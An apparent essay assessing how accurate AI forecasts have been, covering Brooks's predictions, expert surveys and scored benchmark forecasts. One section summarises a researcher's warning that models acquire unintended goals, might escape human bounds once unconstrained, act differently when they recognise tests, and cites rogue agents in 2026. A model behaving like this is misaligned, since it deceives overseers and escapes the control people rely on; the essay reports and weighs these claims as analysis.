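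Brooks's record is impressive, but the scoring favours a sceptic. Only five of the 14 rows in the AI and robotics table give a year by which something will happen. Most of the others give only a "no earlier than" date, and such a prediction counts as accurate however long the event takes. Brooks recognises this, and expects to mark his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, as "not wrong" even though he now considers them wildly optimistic. He also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him or tell how sure he was.

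Brooks judges his own predictions, and some of his rulings are open to dispute. He counts language models as the big thing "beyond deep learning", although he explains in the same post that they are deep neural networks with many more layers. In July he relaxed his definition for the 50-city taxi prediction to include services with remote human helpers, which made it easier for companies to prove him wrong. If he did the same for the one-city prediction, he would probably have to judge it too pessimistic by about eight years, because Waymo was already offering such a service in San Francisco in 2024. He also leaves that prediction open because Waymo's cars still choose where to stop and often don't drop him at his door.

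Brooks's correct predictions are mostly about how slowly machines that move around in the world come into wide use. He credits them to distinguishing how fast new ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change each move, which he thinks other forecasters confuse. His record on software is thinner. He was right that the next big thing would rest on work already published, since the key paper on the architecture behind language models came out in 2017. But he did not foresee that it would be language models, and as late as January 2023 he thought it might be a mixture of neural networks and symbolic reasoning. None of his 2018 predictions concerns agents that write code, where recent progress has been fastest. In January 2026 he wrote that coding assistants had made real progress in a "narrow" field.

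Brooks made five further predictions in 2025 for the decade to the end of 2035. He expects robot hands to remain "pathetic" next to human ones and walking humanoid robots to remain unsafe to stand near. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has an interest in that question, though he also spent years building humanoids. He predicts that companies will surround language models with mechanisms that keep them "boxed in". That prediction will be hard to judge in 2036, because almost any safeguard could count as such a mechanism.

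### An experienced researcher who became alarmed

*Personal Statement on AI Risk* appeared online on 14 September 2026. The journalist Webb Wright (2026), in *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*, identified its author as Daniel Selsam of OpenAI. Selsam writes that he has worked on AI for more than fifteen years, using very different methods. He worked on probabilistic programming languages at MIT and on the Lean theorem prover, a program for checking mathematical proofs, at Microsoft. For his doctorate at Stanford he trained neural networks to reason. At OpenAI, which he joined almost five years earlier, he helped develop the step-by-step reasoning of language models and, more recently, ways to train them on less data.

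Selsam had expected language models to follow the pattern of earlier methods that people called AI, which, he writes, repeatedly turned into ordinary, bounded and plainly harmless technology once researchers understood them. He still agrees with the critics that models need an extraordinary amount of data to become competent, and that they are far behind people if intelligence means turning experience into competence efficiently. He also agrees that models are frozen after training and then learn only superficially, and that high benchmark scores may partly reflect how hard it is to create test situations as new and hostile as real ones.

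He no longer thinks these weaknesses limit the danger much, because a model that learns inefficiently can still become more able to "steer the world". He describes AI research as a fairly simple game of improving a few chosen measures, which has usually made models more powerful, and says models now help with this work. They have sped up coding dramatically, but people still have to interpret ambiguous experiments, decide what to scale up and wait for large runs to finish, and he sees "no clear trend to extrapolate yet" for any of these. He accepts that returns may diminish, but thinks there is a real possibility that models will improve dramatically again within a few years.

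His argument that this would be dangerous has two premises. The first is that training gives models goals that nobody intended, and that models often do extreme things to achieve them. The second is that being able to overpower humanity would open up many new ways to achieve those goals. He concludes that nobody should be confident that a model would stay within its intended bounds if it ever realised that people could no longer constrain it. He cites the rogue agents of 2026 as evidence for the first premise. He accepts that basic precautions could have stopped them, but says that even someone who knew every mistake would not have predicted how the agents behaved.

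Selsam's case weakens the idea that long experience makes practitioners less worried. His career is at least as long and varied as those of many practitioners who think such fears are overblown. He shares much of their view of what the models cannot do but draws a different conclusion from it. His forecast is no easier to score than Karpathy's, however, because "a real possibility" and "the next few years" would fit almost any outcome.

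Selsam also thinks models are getting so good at recognising tests that further experiments will reveal almost nothing about how they would behave if they were free. If he is right, an unsafe model would look safe, so years of good behaviour in tests would not count against his view, which makes it harder to disprove than most forecasts. He may be right, but then the case for alarm has to rest on his argument and on evidence from before the tests stopped working. Outsiders can still check one part of his view by measuring how often models can tell a test from real use.

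### Why these cases do not give an error rate

Nobody knows how many forecasts AI experts have made in total, so counting the famous failures can't show whether they are usually wrong. Forty misses would be an error rate of 80% if there were 50 forecasts, but 1% if there were 4,000.

People also collect failed predictions on purpose. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions labels each entry "falsified" or "open" and has no label for a forecast that came true. It contains far more forecasts that AI would arrive soon than claims that it never would, partly because a forecast with a deadline fails on a known day, while a claim of "never" has no date on which to check it. News coverage is selective too. Wright reported Selsam's statement along with warnings from two other researchers who had just left Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but colleagues who saw the same systems and weren't alarmed had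 no reason to publish anything.

When a prediction is vague, whoever keeps the list has to decide how to score it. In 2016 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". The Archive gives this prediction a deadline of 2021, which does not appear in the quotation, and counts it as false. A fair judge using a deadline of 2026 might decide differently.

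In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a database of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts contradicted one another widely, and their dates resembled those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Simon's 1965 forecast, which gave 20 years, fits this pattern. A date 20 years away is close enough to interest people, and the forecaster is unlikely to have to explain a failure soon.

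This is some evidence that expertise added little to such dates, but it is not an error rate either. Most of the deadlines had not passed in 2012, so the comparison was of the dates people gave, not their results. The database also includes only people who chose to publish a date, and non-experts may simply have repeated what they heard from experts. *AI prediction case study 2* takes its discussion of Dreyfus from a paper the two researchers wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the lessons of famous predictions. Such predictions help show how forecasters go wrong, but they are famous partly because of how they turned out.

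Brooks fixed his list of predictions in advance and reports on all of them, so readers can compare his misses with the total. But the list covers only one forecaster, and he scores it himself. Estimating how often experts in general are wrong would require choosing the forecasters before the outcome is known, asking them all the same precisely worded question and keeping every answer.

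## Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Surveys meet part of that standard and also reach researchers who would never have published a forecast. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022 and 2023. She ran a fourth round in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" in October 2025, when she wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods.

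### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The survey goes to people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. In 2016 and 2022 it covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the organisers added three conferences and a journal, and emailed every author whose address they could find. They offered $50 for taking part, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 people answered in 2023, or 15% of those the organisers reached, compared with 738 people, or 17%, in 2022.

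Two of the questions are about when machines will match people at everything. In one, respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. In the other, they estimate when it will be possible to build machines that do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than the people now in it. In both, respondents are to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

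Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the years in which the average reached 10% and 50%.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that machines can do every task better | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
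| 10% chance that all occupations are automatable | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance that all occupations are automatable | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in about 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023, respondents from the two original conferences gave nearly the same date as those from the four new venues, so the wider sample doesn't explain the 13-year change.

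The 2023 respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a website that takes payments. They gave all but six at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Grace and colleagues compare 18 tasks with the 2016 survey. The forecast dates for 15 of them had moved later by 2023, even though the forecast date for AI doing every task had moved earlier.

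### Tasks and occupations

Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. In the 2023 survey it was 69 years later, and the gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys.

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants got the question about tasks and others the question about occupations, so no respondent had to contradict themselves to produce this gap. The organisers assigned the questions at random, and 1,714 people gave usable answers about tasks and 774 about occupations, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions. The gap must come mainly from what the organisers asked and in what order.

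Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before people estimated when all occupations would be automated, they had to do the same for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job they expected to be among the last automated, which probably made them think about the hardest cases. Their most common choices for the last job were in the category "Computer and Mathematical", which includes programming, where agents have since advanced fastest.

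Answers to another question give some support to the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years from the question about tasks and far from the 93 years from the question about occupations. But machines can do everything only once the slowest area reaches human level, and the median is weak evidence of when that will happen.

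Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the survey's tasks result, which gives the earlier date, had been reported far more widely than its occupations result. He proposes combining the two, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. These figures also depend on taking the median of the individual curves instead of the mean, and he is not at all confident that this is an improvement. The combined estimate prevents selective quotation, but it is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right.

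### Asking for a year or for a probability

The organisers also asked for forecasts in two ways. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated how likely the event was within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled opinion should give the same forecast either way.

Adamczewski lists the raw answers to the tasks question in 2023, which differed depending on how the question was asked. People asked for the number of years gave a median of 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. People asked for the probability gave a median of 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years, so their times for a 10% and a 50% chance were twice as long.

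Grace and colleagues find the same ratio after fitting the curves, with an even chance 17 years from 2023 (2040) for one group and 34 years (2057) for the other. The published date of 2047 falls between these because it combines both groups. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022.

Nobody has established why the wording changes the forecasts or which version produces better ones. One possible explanation is that people spread their probability over whatever range the question offers, so when it offers periods of up to 40 years, they infer that 40 years is a reasonable time to wait. A change in wording can move the date by 17 years, which is more than the 13-year shift that made the 2023 survey news. That 13-year shift is still real, because the organisers used both versions each time and the change was significant among people who had to supply the years.

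Forecasts also vary widely around the average. On Adamczewski's combined measure, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For occupations alone, the answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and 100%. Yet when some respondents were asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing, only 10% said "a lot", so many of them must have been wrong about what their colleagues think.

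### Asking the same people again

If these opinions reflected a stable view of the field, researchers should give similar answers a few years apart, or change them for a reason. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, tested this in 2019 by writing to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 people who had answered the tasks question in the same form both times.

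Between 2016 and 2019, the combined date for these 49 people moved from 2062 to 2076, so the wait they expected grew from 46 years to 57, even though the field had made three more years of progress.

With so few people, the change was not statistically significant, and the two versions of the question again produced different results. Among the 27 people who answered in years, the median time until an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 47 years in 2016 and 40 years in 2019, so the implied date barely moved, from 2063 to 2059. Among the 22 who gave probabilities, the median chance of it arriving within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%.

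Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 296 new people, whose combined forecast was 2060. The 2016 answers give 2058 when analysed in the same way. The two dates are not directly comparable because the new group had an easier target: machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 survey changed the wording of many questions.

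Each new respondent also estimated when AI would reach three narrower achievements, such as writing a bestselling novel. People who expected human-level AI early did not expect these achievements any earlier than others did. The lack of any visible link suggests that many people answer the long-range question without working from their view of nearer progress, perhaps relying on a general impression.

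### Seniority and citations

If the argument from experience is right, people who have spent longer in the field should answer differently from newcomers. The surveys so far show little sign of this in the dates people forecast. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence. But each group compared had only 36 to 65 people, so the analysis could have missed a moderate difference. Zhang and colleagues, with 289 people, also found that neither citations nor years since a first degree predicted the date people gave.

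Where respondents had studied made more difference to their forecasts. In the 2023 survey, those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than other respondents did, and the 2016 and 2019 surveys found a gap in the same direction. Nothing suggests that these researchers had better information, so the gap may reflect culture or how people read the question.

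Experience mattered slightly more for judgements of risk, with very experienced researchers a little less worried. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction. The share was 51% among those with ten or more years in their field and 48% among those with twenty or more. Among researchers with more than 10,000 citations it was 56%, close to the figure for all respondents.

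These comparisons cover few of the practitioners whose judgement is in dispute. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and engineers who build AI products but don't publish papers were not invited.

### The charge of a biased selection

Critics say that people who worry about AI are more likely to answer such surveys, and that the organisers want worrying results. An older survey shows how much selection can matter. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The response rate was 10% in a Greek AI association and 29% among the 100 most-cited AI authors, but 65% among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence that Müller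 and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The conference group's median date for a 50% chance was 2040, while the other three groups' medians ranged from 2048 to 2050. Because the conference group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, the overall median was also 2040.

Grace's survey avoids this problem by inviting authors from a fixed list of venues. In her reply to the critics, Grace adds that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people left when they saw questions about extinction. She also reports that only about 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and that those who had thought about them little or very little gave the same median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment as the whole group (5%).

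Grace also defends the response rate. Surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get around 10%, and a larger one led from University College London got 4%. The survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also support work on AI risk. Grace says that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias.

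Grace's argument is good on her main point, since worried campaigners cannot have produced the 5% median if people with little interest in the subject gave it too. It is weaker on people who don't take part because they think such questions are silly. She acknowledges that some do this, and that surveys can't fully eliminate this kind of bias. The respondents' low interest also weakens their forecasts. Only 7.6% had thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, so the dates are mostly quick guesses by people who know the technology but have seldom considered the question.

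### The survey of AAAI members

In a 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 members, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to yield AGI. The question was about a method and gave no date, though practitioners who doubt that strong AI is near often cite the result. Someone can think that scaling alone will fail and still expect researchers to find what is missing within a few years. The meaning of "current methods" is also unclear, because companies keep changing how they train their models.

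### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, began surveying the same panel of people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, which includes computer scientists, economists, technologists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. The institute also puts the same questions to members of the public. Because the panel is fixed, the institute can distinguish changes in members' views from changes in who answered.

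In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

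Forecasts changed modestly over the nine months, despite fast progress. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by that much.

The experts' median date for AGI in the 2026 survey was 2050. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The experts' 25% and 75% dates were 2039 and 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

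This is a much easier target than doing every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Yet the median date is three years later than in Grace's 2023 survey, even though LEAP's respondents answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. The two groups differ, so the later date does not show that anyone became more sceptical. A median date means little unless readers know how the survey defined the target and who responded.

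### Predicting what other panellists will say

An earlier LEAP question caused a dispute. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each as the best description of events. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the question offered only three scenarios. A panellist who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no suitable answer.

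A further problem was that the Forecasting Research Institute had presented the answers as the panellists' own probabilities for the scenarios, though the two can differ greatly. A panellist who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid, should answer 20% for rapid progress, even though her own probability for it is close to zero. A blogger who writes as titotal explained the error in detail and discussed it with the institute. The institute then revised both the report and the post, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

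The institute asked the question this way because nobody can measure "rapid progress" directly, whereas a later vote by the panel can be used to score the answers. The AGI question also relies on a vote, since AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that it has. However, panellists answer that question by giving the probability and date of such a majority, so their answers are actual probabilities, although they are still partly forecasting how experts will use the word "AGI".

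### Agreement and accuracy

The average of many guesses can be more accurate than most of the guesses, because errors in opposite directions cancel. This is the best argument for taking survey averages seriously when the answers vary so much. But averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If a question's wording leads all respondents to give later dates, asking four times as many people gives a more precise estimate of the same distorted average. The 2023 survey had a narrower margin of error than the 2022 one because it had more respondents, and Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents' opinions had not converged.

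Surveys therefore measure how widely researchers' opinions differ and how consistent they are. Long-range forecasts change with the wording of the question, differ by decades between colleagues and seem unconnected to what the same people expect sooner. This is a reason to distrust confident claims that "experts expect" strong AI in a certain year, whether near or far. Surveys can show which researchers are right only through questions whose dates have passed, because even unanimous forecasts could be wrong. Both the 2016 survey and LEAP included some of these questions.

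## Forecasts of AI capabilities scored against what happened

### The short-range answers of the 2016 survey

The 2016 survey asked about human-level AI and 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing Python code. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a leading laboratory could, within a year, build a system to do it. Levermore (2023), writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the median forecast for each task. To allow for the year of building, Levermore compared what the experts expected after 5.5 years with what laboratories had publicly achieved after 6.5 years, by early 2023.

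By this count, ten of the 32 tasks had become feasible, and the forecasts implied about nine. The Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from giving every task a 50% chance. (The score was 0.19 in the first version, before readers persuaded Levermore to change two verdicts.) The experts also had the overall pace about right. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected progress to be 1.5 times as fast.

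The experts knew less about which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would happen, and so gave each a 31% chance, would have matched their score of 0.21. When Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the experts did know something about the order. But that was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27.

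Most of the error came from the experts expecting too little of language models, including at writing code. Levermore rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually downwards, which left 24 of the 32 at 10%. AI had achieved six of those 24 tasks, including transcribing speech, writing Python and answering open-ended questions, and these six account for about 70% of the total penalty. The rounding caused some of that penalty. The experts also expected too much of robots and game-playing programs. Among the seven tasks at 50%, the four that AI had not achieved were beating the best StarCraft players, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry.

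With so few tasks, reclassifying one can change the result. Levermore had counted writing a good high-school essay as not yet feasible, but readers argued under the post that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could already do it. Counting that task as feasible would raise the score to about 0.24. More seriously, a commenter who had been scoring the same forecasts independently, and mostly agreed with Levermore, suspected that the 2016 group had been lucky. Respondents to the 2022 survey still put several tasks about five years away, although ChatGPT managed some of them within months and at least one was already feasible when they answered.

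### A contest on mathematics and exam questions

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group at Berkeley started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes. Forecasters predicted the best score by any AI system on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The two best known were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

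*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. Progress in recognising actions in video was also somewhat faster than forecast. Progress was slower than forecast only on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether a model still recognises images after someone has altered them to fool it.

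The forecasters had some excuse, because the 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict MATH scores for 2026 with no such limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

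Steinhardt thought most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters. In 2021 he had been surprised that the forecasters expected models to score more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He had no recorded predictions from researchers to test his view, so he published his own predictions in July 2022.

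A year later, Steinhardt's forecasts looked good. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best MATH score had reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were far off on MMLU for the second year in a row.

Steinhardt also ranked AI experts above superforecasters, using forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. This ranking was provisional because the tournament had asked about 2024, and he could only compare its forecasts with a newer Metaculus forecast for that year. The experts' advantage may have come partly from knowing about recent results. In their first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, because they had missed Minerva, a model that had just reached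 50%.

He had not expected experts to come out ahead. His explanation is that he had formed his low opinion of their forecasts in hallway conversations, whereas in the tournament they had to give numbers and could earn a little money by being right. If he is right, practitioners may forecast better when asked for probabilities than their interviews suggest.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

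The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, with four stages of forecasting and discussion. Of the 169 participants, some were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

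Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of the four AI benchmark questions.

| What happened | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
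| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the experts' Brier score is (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84 and the superforecasters' is (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score. The scores are close, although the experts had thought a gold medal nearly four times as likely. If all four rows are treated as yes-or-no questions, the experts average 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Both groups would have done much better by answering 50% each time, which scores 0.25. However, all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to miss on every row. The four misses are therefore closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

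The groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. This is compatible with the experts' lead on AI because most topics were outside AI, such as bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons, and the institute scored experts in their own fields.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The AI experts may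 have been more accurate because they understood the technology better, or because experts tend to be optimistic about their own field and in AI that optimism happened to be justified. Four linked benchmark questions are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, always predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Many questions were about quantities that move slowly or unlikely events that then did not happen. When an unlikely event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance scores 0.0025 and one who gave it 10% scores 0.01, while a rule that always predicts no change scores a perfect 0. Allowing for surprises therefore makes a forecaster's score slightly worse each time none occurs, and helps overall only if enough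 of them do occur. People are also less consistent than a formula, as in the studies of clinicians that Meehl reviewed. However, predicting no change would have been badly wrong on the benchmark questions, so these results do not show that it is a good way to forecast AI.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

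The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions is weak evidence of who is right on such matters, and it was unrelated to how large they thought the long-run risk was.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

The tournament's participants made forecasts up to three years ahead, all before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, covered a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people who followed AI closely predicted where it would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the answers.

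Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they do not represent the field. About 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of them had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in Grace's surveys did. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly.

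| Question for the end of 2025 | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert reference) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
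| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and moderately off on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld. Timing helped on FrontierMath, because while the survey was open OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on the benchmark. Forecasts made before the announcement were on average too low, and those made afterwards were slightly too high. OSWorld is a poor test of the forecasts because its maintainers changed most of the tasks during the year.

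Cybench was the one benchmark that respondents clearly misjudged. Some called it hard and did not consider how fast scores had been rising. Others wrongly expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because skill at hacking would bring scrutiny.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would go from low to medium and 65% that model autonomy would do the same, and both did. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks the median chance of a rise from medium to high was 30%, and that rise happened too. Together the three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as saying 50% throughout. (A fourth question, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.)

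Many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent truly new biological threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but under OpenAI's definition a model could also reach "high" by giving meaningful help to somebody with only basic training. Respondents thought that unlikely, but it was the reason OpenAI raised the level. These questions measure capability only indirectly, because the company decides both what the levels mean and when a model has reached one.

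The largest error was in the revenue forecasts. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on an old number for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the result. Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. They could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with about 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

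The group expected AI to transform the world within years, but it underestimated AI revenue over the next twelve months and overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Respondents who forecast high public concern had expected job losses and safety fears to become major topics during 2025.

The survey's respondents were about right on benchmarks, but this is little evidence that human-level AI is on track for 2030, their median date. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls that inference naive. Epoch AI found no significant difference in benchmark accuracy between respondents who expected human-level AI by the end of 2030 and those who expected it later, though the later group did slightly better. People can agree on next year's scores and still differ by decades about strong AI, because they disagree about how much the scores mean.

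The AI Futures Project had also published a forecast of much faster progress, the scenario *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), its staff compared the scenario's predictions with events and concluded that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by the middle of the year, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The 65% figure depends on how the staff weighted the categories, and a plain average over the individual predictions gives 75%. By either measure, progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario predicted. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), however, found that agentic coding had progressed faster than the staff expected over the previous three to five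 months.

### Forecasts for 2026 so far

A second AI Digest survey closed on 25 January 2026. Its questions run until 31 December, so there are no scores yet. One of them is how fast METR's time horizon will double during the year. Traders in a Manifold prediction market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, give a 53% chance of a doubling time below four months and a 5% chance of one above seven months.

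Cotra's forecast is the best documented of those for 2026. She had come third in the 2025 survey, but by her own account her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for revenue, which she predicted would be about $17 billion. In January she forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, mostly by extrapolating the trend. She explained on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she went higher because growth might have sped up recently.

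Extrapolating a trend requires judgement about which past period to use, and that choice made a large difference here. The longest measured horizon was then 4 hours and 49 minutes. It would reach about 16 hours in a year if it doubled every 210 days, the long-run rate, and about 31 hours if it doubled every 135 days, the rate Greenblatt found for 2025. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours lay between the two. When Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at around 12 hours in February, the horizon had already completed about 1.3 of the 2.3 doublings her median implied for the whole year, and she revised her forecast upwards.

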